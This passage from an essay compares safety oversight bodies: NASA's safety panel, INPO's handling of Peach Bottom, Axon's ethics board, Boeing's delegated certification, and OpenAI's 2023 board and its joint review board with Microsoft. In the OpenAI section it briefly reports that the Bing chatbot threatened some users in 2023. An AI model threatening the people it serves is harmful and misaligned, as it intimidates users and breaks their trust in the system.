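Whatever the motive, NASA could replace most of a panel that Congress had created, in the middle of its work, without asking Congress. John Stewart, a consultant who had argued for years that NASA's staff cuts were becoming dangerous, had to leave before he could use much of his latest research at two NASA centres. The new members listed in Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers* (2003) included Forrest McCartney, who had run the Kennedy Space Center, and Robert Sieck, who had directed shuttle processing there. Both knew the shuttle very well but had helped run the operation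 they now had to judge.

The new panel did not last long either. In August 2003 the Columbia investigators reported that the panel lacked influence, and senators complained that it had missed signs of danger. All nine members resigned the following month. Their chair, Shirley McCarty, spoke of "a very big sense of frustration", according to CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*. She said NASA had not been receptive when the panel proposed a crew escape system and a flight safety officer who did not report to the people running the flight. The second proposal was close to what the Columbia investigators had just recommended.

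That November NASA appointed new members, none of whom had worked for the agency or its contractors. In December 2005 Congress strengthened the panel by law. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires the panel to report every year to the administrator and Congress, and required its first report under the new law to assess NASA's management and safety culture. Congress left NASA in charge of the panel's appointments and budget.

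Because the panel reports to Congress, lawmakers can turn its advice into a requirement. In 2021 the panel urged NASA to manage its separate Moon projects as one programme. A 2022 law required NASA to create a single office for them, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credited that office with bringing the projects under one hierarchy. It is hard to say how much the panel contributed to these changes.

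The panel still depends heavily on what people at NASA tell it. Its members don't normally do detailed technical analysis, and they learn about safety culture largely by asking leaders how they handle risk. In the same annual report, they called open retaliation against anyone who raised a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely". A year later, the Starliner investigators reported that it had been hard to dissent. Both accounts may be accurate, because managers can wear people down without punishing them, but a part-time panel is likely to miss that kind of pressure.

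### How nuclear operators put pressure on one another

Utilities founded INPO as a private membership organization in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In March of that year a valve stuck open at the plant, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The utilities created INPO to share such lessons and to hold every plant to standards above the legal minimum.

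INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. The team watches crews at work, writes up its findings, and presents them to the utility's chief executive at an "exit meeting". INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and shows the ratings to the assembled chief executives of the other utilities, so that an executive with a failing plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that the involvement of chief executives was "the key to the success of INPO".

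Those colleagues care because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this idea. Rees describes the result as "communitarian regulation", in which an industry develops a shared morality and its members enforce it on one another. He judges it a surprising success.

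A bad evaluation brings financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers them only if INPO sends it each evaluation report, so a company that would have to pay for an accident also sees the bad evaluation.

Besides the insurer, utilities answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a reactor to shut down. After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered inspecting how well utilities managed their plants. The industry resisted, and by the mid-1980s the NRC was deferring to INPO's programme, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). This gave the utilities another reason to make INPO work, because if it failed, the NRC could inspect plant management itself.

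### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted nearly all of this pressure for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

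INPO had found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett. It returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 he met Austin and Everett privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The company had not trained the operators on similar mistakes at other plants. The NRC criticised the company's managers that June, and its chairman met Everett privately in November. At its next inspection, INPO found some improvement and changed the rating from 5 to 4.

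Late in 1986 the company placed six General Electric engineers on the control room shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's inspectors had repeatedly noted weak supervision but had not discovered how bad things were, presumably because crews behave better when inspectors are in the room.

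Even then the company mainly blamed the operators. Pate told the board's committee in August that the company's basic approach had not changed, and in September INPO returned the plant's rating to 5. When INPO's team listed the remaining problems in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to show INPO its own investigation of the sleeping. It eventually let an INPO manager read the interview notes, a stack about seven inches thick. Witnesses described video games, paper-ball fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

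In the January letter, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held head office responsible. He also asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the utilities that co-owned the plant, and the heads of the NRC. INPO, which normally keeps its findings private, asked for the letter to become public. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire, as recorded in the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988).

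The timing suggests that the letter helped to push both men out, but INPO was not the only source of pressure. The shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million by then, the NRC had publicly rejected the company's explanation of what went wrong, and Pennsylvania's governor had asked for hearings on its management. A later NRC review attributed the company's change of course to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". It is much clearer that private advice had failed, because two years of warnings to the chief executive, along with the lowest possible rating, did not fix the plant. The leadership changed only after a regulator had closed the plant and Pate had gone over the executives' heads to the people who could replace them.

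Pate also made an argument against oversight bodies. To reassure the NRC, the company planned quality controllers on every shift, a management assistance staff, a bigger review board, outside experts to advise the directors, and regular meetings to assess the oversight itself. Pate accepted that some of this was necessary but thought it was too much in total. He argued that employees would conclude that top management did not trust the people running the plant, and that those people would feel less responsible for it. As an example, he cited the General Electric engineers, whose presence he thought had probably made the operators behave worse. He may well have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might not have found out about the operators' behavior.

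### Secrecy, and whether INPO works

INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating fifteen months before the shutdown, but people living nearby had no way of knowing. The campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project sued to make the NRC release the INPO reports it held. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), heard in the federal district court in Washington, INPO said unequivocally that it would stop sharing reports with the NRC if they became public. An appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

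INPO's defenders reply that secrecy encourages candour, because engineers will admit mistakes to other engineers if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and inspectors can be blunter in private. This is plausible, and Pate's letters to Everett were certainly blunt. But despite the secrecy, Philadelphia Electric tried to keep its investigation from INPO as well, and INPO's most forceful act in the affair was to ask for publication. Secrecy may therefore be most useful when inspectors can threaten to end it.

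Supporters also point to the industry's results. According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years. However, running time measures reliability more directly than safety. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the increase, but nobody knows how much, because the industry changed in other ways over the same period. The NRC tightened its rules, strong operators bought plants from weak ones, and several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made idle reactors more costly for their owners.

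Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, uses INPO's high standards as evidence against it. INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so any plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's, and INPO failed to correct it in time. His examples include Davis-Besse, where in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, and D. C. Cook in Michigan, which belongs to Morris's company. These cases are good evidence that INPO sometimes fails, but they don't show how often. Plants that INPO corrects in time never make the news, and the ratings are secret, so outsiders can't count them.

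### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018, with members from universities, police forces, technology and civil rights groups. The board could question Axon about products in development and publish its views, but it could not block a product. In 2019 it recommended keeping face recognition off police body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed. The concession was real, but Axon gave up little, because it had no such product on sale and accepted that the technology was not ready.

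The board's next big disagreement with Axon was over drones armed with Tasers, which the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, badly wanted. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against letting police try them, even in a limited pilot. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had learned of the plan only shortly before and had asked him to hold back, and the board objected publicly the same day. Within days Smith paused the project and nine members, a clear majority, resigned. He said he had wanted to start a public discussion and that they had left before he could answer their questions.

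The eight-to-four vote did not stop the announcement. Publicity seems to have had more effect, but the announcement also drew heavy criticism from people outside the board, and the pause and the resignations came too close together to show which caused which. Resigning also ended whatever influence the nine members had left. Axon later created a different advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The ethics board had at least lasted four years, whereas Google dissolved its outside AI council in 2019 about a week after announcing it.

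### What gives advice force

| Question | NASA's safety panel | INPO | Axon's ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | NASA's administrator appoints the members, and NASA pays | The utilities pay for it jointly, so no single plant controls it | Axon set it up and could end it |
| Veto | None | None, but the insurer and the NRC can act on what it finds | None |
| Sight | Wide access, very few staff, little analysis of its own | Experienced engineers on site, though a utility can hold back records | Whatever Axon chose to show it |
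| Staying power | Only Congress can abolish it, but NASA can replace its members | In place since 1979, and a utility that left could lose its insurance | None, because Axon could bypass or replace it |

None of these bodies could veto anything. INPO's advice had more force mainly because it also went to people who could hurt the utility. The NASA panel could appeal to Congress, but in 2002 Congress was a poor enforcer because its own funding decisions were part of the problem. Blomberg was asking it for money, and after the accident the chairman of the House Science Committee said he still believed NASA had been adequately funded. Axon's board could appeal only to the public.

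The precision of the advice also matters. INPO gave Everett a number and a table of problems that had recurred every year since 1984. Blomberg could not say which part of the shuttle would fail or when, so an administrator with a fixed budget could agree with him and still launch the next flight.

Three cases are too few to prove any of this. INPO differs from the other two bodies in almost every respect, so its influence might come from its inspectors' skill or the fear caused by Three Mile Island, rather than from who reads its reports.

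Other industries, including oil and gas exploration, refining and medicine, have considered copying INPO. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran it, gave some reasons why that may be hard. A single accident had transformed the nuclear industry, and its companies served separate regions, competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would find it much harder to let a rival's engineers inspect their work, even though a disaster at one company could lead to regulation of them all.

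## Boeing: safety approval by the company's own employees

Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft as safe. They act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner design before the manufacturer can sell it. Of the older arrangements, this one is closest to a safety team inside an AI company, because the people who check the product work for a private firm under commercial pressure, which for Boeing includes direct competition from Airbus. The main difference is that Boeing has a regulator that can take the work back.

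### How delegation works

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for more than fifty years, because they know the aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough people to check everything. Regulators in other countries do the same. A delegated engineer reviews designs and test results and decides whether they meet a regulation, and that decision counts as the FAA's own. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

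The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it introduced a system, completed in 2009, under which it authorises a whole company and the company chooses the engineers. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives". They dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, and he thought the new system lacked that check.

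The FAA office that oversaw all this had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior.

### What the representatives knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command, based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

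The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. It had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

Some of Boeing's representatives saw signs of problems with MCAS. In a simulator, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew about this test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it. In 2016 another representative asked whether MCAS could keep activating while pilots tried to correct it. Colleagues decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA never heard about the question.

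In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a representative approved. Boeing later told the House committee that the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee said this reply left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

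The FAA also failed to share information internally. Its test pilots learned in 2016 that Boeing had redesigned MCAS to make it more powerful, but the FAA office overseeing Boeing found out only after the first crash.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in a harsh tone, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. Worryingly, they may have been largely right. As with the shuttle's O-rings, people compared each problem with a written requirement, found no violation and carried on.

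### The 2016 survey

The FAA already had reason to doubt the representatives' independence. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing and had found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were arguing for the company instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would stop advocating for the company.

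That November, Boeing surveyed the unit, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 80 per cent of those had encountered it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, deadlines and the confusion of working for both Boeing and the FAA.

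Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that 97 per cent of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. That figure does not show whether they were afraid to report it. Muilenburg accepted that competitive pressure existed but said it "never takes priority over safety". His chief engineer said that Boeing trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it.

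Only about a third of the representatives took part, so the true share may be lower or higher than 39 per cent. But about 200 people had felt pressure, which is more than one in eight of those signing for the FAA even if nobody else had felt any. The survey can't show whether pressure changed any particular decision on the MAX.

### A board with no safety committee

Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that assembles the MAX, wrote to every Boeing director on 19 February 2019. He described exhausted workers, schedule pressure and quality problems, and asked the board to look into them. He had urged managers to halt production the previous summer. None of the directors replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems contributed to either crash, but the directors could not have known that at the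 time.

Shareholders then sued the directors on the company's behalf, alleging that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no adequate system for learning about safety problems. On 7 September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge in Delaware, allowed most of the case to proceed. She concluded that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged both that the board set up no safety oversight before the first crash and that it ignored warnings afterward (The D&O Diary, 2021). She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Zurn ruled only on whether the allegations were strong enough to go forward, and the case never reached trial.

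The ruling rests on two earlier Delaware cases, *Caremark* (1996) and *Marchand* (2019), according to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021). Under them, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win such cases. According to *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), the Boeing ruling mattered because it showed that even independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee a core safety risk. The defendants settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

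OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, so their directors have a similar duty. This duty gives the public limited protection, because the shareholders were suing over Boeing's losses, and the passengers' deaths mattered legally because they had cost the company money. In a 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to oversee critical safety risks through a committee and to document the work so they could show it to shareholders, but a board can do both without making the product any safer.

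### What Boeing and Congress changed

Boeing began reforming its safety oversight well before the ruling. In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, production and operation of its aircraft. Boeing also set up a product safety organisation that reported to both the committee and the chief engineer, and had all the company's engineers report to the chief engineer rather than to the business units. It opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the management of its delegated staff from the teams designing aircraft, and a year later it appointed an ombudsperson for those staff. Boeing called this "a series of meaningful changes" and the start of a "safety journey".

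Congress changed the delegation rules in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA must approve each new representative a large aircraft manufacturer selects, and supervisors may not interfere with the representatives' work. The law also required a panel of outside experts, FAA staff and union representatives to examine how well Boeing's reforms were working.

The panel had nearly finished its work when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Everyone aboard survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug in the factory to allow a repair, then refitted it without the four bolts that held it in place. They had left no record of the removal. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight, and said the FAA's ineffective surveillance had contributed.

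### The 2024 expert panel

The experts interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and reviewed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, contains their 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

They found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against delegated staff but had not removed them, because ordinary managers could still influence a representative's salary and layoff ranking. A representative's company supervisor also took part in the yearly audit of the work done for the FAA. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so for them the change existed only "on paper". Others said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated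 them differently or moved them to work they had not asked for.

Employees outside the delegated staff also feared reporting concerns. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their own managers, who did not always enter the concerns into the company's safety system. Managers might also have to investigate complaints from within their own reporting chains.

The panel asked Boeing for figures showing that its measures to protect the delegated staff worked, but Boeing provided none. In 2022, product safety made up only about 4 per cent of the annual bonus award for executives. The panel also noticed that Boeing had revised its main safety manual with only the words "Major Rewrite" as explanation. In August 2023, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". It is harder to hold anyone to the new wording, though the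 change may have been harmless.

These findings come mostly from interviews, and the panel did not estimate how common retaliation was. Its members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so readers can't check much of the evidence. But the FAA, which had its own failings to defend, accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) and said that it and Boeing were acting on them.

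### Getting the authority back

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, the agency said, an employee outside the delegated unit pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Representatives had described this kind of pressure in 2016, and this incident came after nearly all the reforms.

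In September 2025 the FAA began to return Boeing's authority to certify that each finished aircraft is airworthy, which is a separate step from approving the design. The FAA had taken over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA and Boeing inspectors then did the job in alternating weeks and reached similar findings. On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. By then the FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production, imposed after the door plug accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

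Alternating weeks was a sensible test, and it gave better evidence than the panel could get from Boeing. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so the test is weaker evidence of how they will behave under a tight deadline once nobody is comparing. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, argued that government inspectors could now spend more time finding defects earlier in production. The door plug case supports his argument, because the cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts by the final inspection.

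### How far a representative's refusal goes

Boeing's delegated staff are now more independent than they were when they certified the MAX, because the FAA has to approve new ones. But Boeing still selects them, pays them and makes decisions about their careers. Reviewers inside an AI company depend on their employer in the same way, and usually no outside agency has to approve their appointment.

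A representative can refuse to sign, and Boeing cannot overrule the refusal on its own. Boeing can, however, take the dispute to the FAA's managers, and the refusal then stands only if they support it. FAA staff told the expert panel that in some cases these managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overrode both the representative and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

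The representatives see far more than an outside inspector could, but it is hard to decide how much they should pass on. The House committee wanted them to tell the FAA much more, whereas the expert panel thought the FAA was already asking them about matters beyond their delegated work and told it to stop. The panel's concern was reasonable, because some engineers were already reluctant to discuss compliance with representatives and would probably say even less if the representatives passed on everything they heard. But the silence over MCAS did much more harm. A narrow duty to report any test result that a pilot rates as catastrophic would have covered the ten-second test without requiring representatives to report everything else.

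Boeing would find it hard to weaken delegation, because it rests on federal law and the FAA can withdraw it. The Aerospace Safety Committee has less protection because the board created it and could dissolve it, though after the Delaware ruling any director who voted to do so would be taking a legal risk. The more likely danger is a loss of skill. The expert panel found that experienced representatives were leaving without being replaced, and that the FAA was losing the people who oversee them.

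## OpenAI's 2023 board and its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft

In 2023, formal power over OpenAI's safety decisions lay with two bodies, the board of directors of the nonprofit that controlled its commercial company and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft tested a model without the DSB's approval. The directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. No regulator backed either body in the way the FAA can back one of Boeing's delegated engineers who refuses to sign.

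Much of the evidence comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors, because the case did not depend on that.

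### What needed the DSB's approval

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the DSB's processes in 2021, and each described them in 2023 in papers for the British government's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The companies had agreed on the thresholds, according to Microsoft, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product.

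For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. This work included trying to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, having outsiders test it. The DSB also looked at what the model could do. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product and could add safeguards such as content filters.

The DSB had a say only over whether to deploy a model, not whether to train it. Neither company's description named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether they were safety specialists or executives with products to launch. The companies also did not explain how the DSB voted, what happened if the two sides disagreed, or whether a chief executive could overrule it. Read literally, the descriptions meant that a refusal should have stopped a launch by either company. But they stated no penalty for launching anyway, and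 nobody outside the two companies could have imposed one.

A joint panel has one advantage over a purely internal one, which is that each company had a reason to ask awkward questions because it could suffer from the other's carelessness, much as nuclear utilities suffer from one another's accidents. However, both companies also stood to make money from the same release.

### The test in India

In 2022, before GPT-4 was publicly known, Microsoft tested an early version that the DSB had not reviewed on some Bing users in India. Rosie Campbell, a former member of one of OpenAI's safety teams, described the episode to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

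Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that the directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. Windows Central gives the same account. Hagey also reported that, at about the same time, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of them.

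In June 2024 Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that they had included an early version of GPT-4 that the DSB had not reviewed beforehand. The newspaper's source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also said the DSB had done nothing to stop a wider launch after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. He was repeating what colleagues had told him, so this is less certain. But when Microsoft opened the chatbot to many more people in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some of them, which is the sort of fault a review before release should catch.

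In their papers for the summit, the companies cited GPT-4 as an example of the DSB doing its job. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment" and said the review had provided "valuable lessons". Neither company's description of the DSB mentioned that Microsoft had made the model available to users first, so a reader in October 2023 would have concluded that the process had worked as designed.

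### What Altman told Mira Murati

The trial produced better evidence about a later model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the DSB, according to AI Directory.

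Murati heard Altman's statement herself, so her testimony is strong evidence of what he said. It is weaker evidence that he lied, because he might have misunderstood or misremembered Kwon's advice. She also said Altman had a wider habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

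Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman about the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The defence argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor and that some of the evidence was hearsay. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had written a memo to the directors accusing Altman of lying about this incident. Under questioning in October 2025, Sutskever admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB.

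Whoever is right about Altman's motives, one remark about legal advice nearly kept the DSB from reviewing a model. The review happened because a senior executive checked the remark. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to decide for itself what counted as an anomaly, and the DSB needed a similar power to decide which models it should review.

### Whether the DSB still exists

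OpenAI restructured in October 2025, turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. No public source establishes whether the Deployment Safety Board survived. OpenAI had already described a different chain of review. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, those leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

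Microsoft now trains its own general-purpose models. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an internal release review system to which staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in a year. Each company therefore has its own process and less need for a joint one. The DSB may still meet, or it may have lapsed without an announcement. Both companies had warned in 2023 that it might "evolve".

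### The directors' powers and what they knew

In a 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2022, the directors did not always hear about releases. Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" and took this as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him (Lopatto, 2026).

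OpenAI's later directors replied in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair defence of the launch, since few people at OpenAI expected it to matter much, but it doesn't explain the silence about India.

The directors' legal powers were much greater than their knowledge. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat despite having invested billions of dollars. Any four of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held three of the seats. Outsiders held the other three: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

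Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it only to those directors, in a self-deleting email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussions. McCauley testified that the board was also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and that doubts were growing about whether the board really oversaw the commercial company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

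### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair of the board. Their stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but their announcement gave no examples. Toner later testified that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event. That is a reasonable ground for dismissal, but it is hard to explain to employees in a paragraph.

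The directors made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, and McCauley heard that he and Altman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati stayed in touch with both Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. When Altman texted to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune's (2026) report from the trial.

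On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

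At a meeting with the directors, executives argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would betray its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, because a charity that exists to protect humanity might have to close a dangerous company. But Sutskever thought her claim was clearly wrong about OpenAI in 2023, and employees who heard about the remark had good reason to fear for their jobs.

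Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

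OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot check the last point. It may be true in a narrow sense, since the directors did not claim that any particular model was dangerous. But some of the statements they had stopped trusting were about safety approvals.

### Was the power hollow, or did the directors use it badly?

A developer depends on researchers and engineers who can resign at any time. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so it could offer Altman something close to a copy of the company. Employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On this reading, the directors could in practice dismiss Altman only if the staff accepted it.

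The best evidence for this comes from people who had little reason to support Altman. Campbell signed the letter because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman but backed his return because she thought the company might fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Once a mass departure looked likely, even an employee who agreed with the directors had a good reason to sign.

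But the directors did a lot to make it look likely. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Secrecy may have been necessary before the vote, but the directors had not prepared a detailed explanation to give afterwards or made sure that their interim chief executive would support them. Some of their evidence was also weak. Sutskever had repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's departures from earlier jobs that he had heard only from Murati and had not tried to verify.

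The board had better material in the India test and the missing approvals, which were specific and could have been checked against the DSB's records. Zack Pate's letter about Peach Bottom was similarly detailed, though he also had a regulator's backing. Employees who had seen a dated list of skipped approvals might have hesitated before signing.

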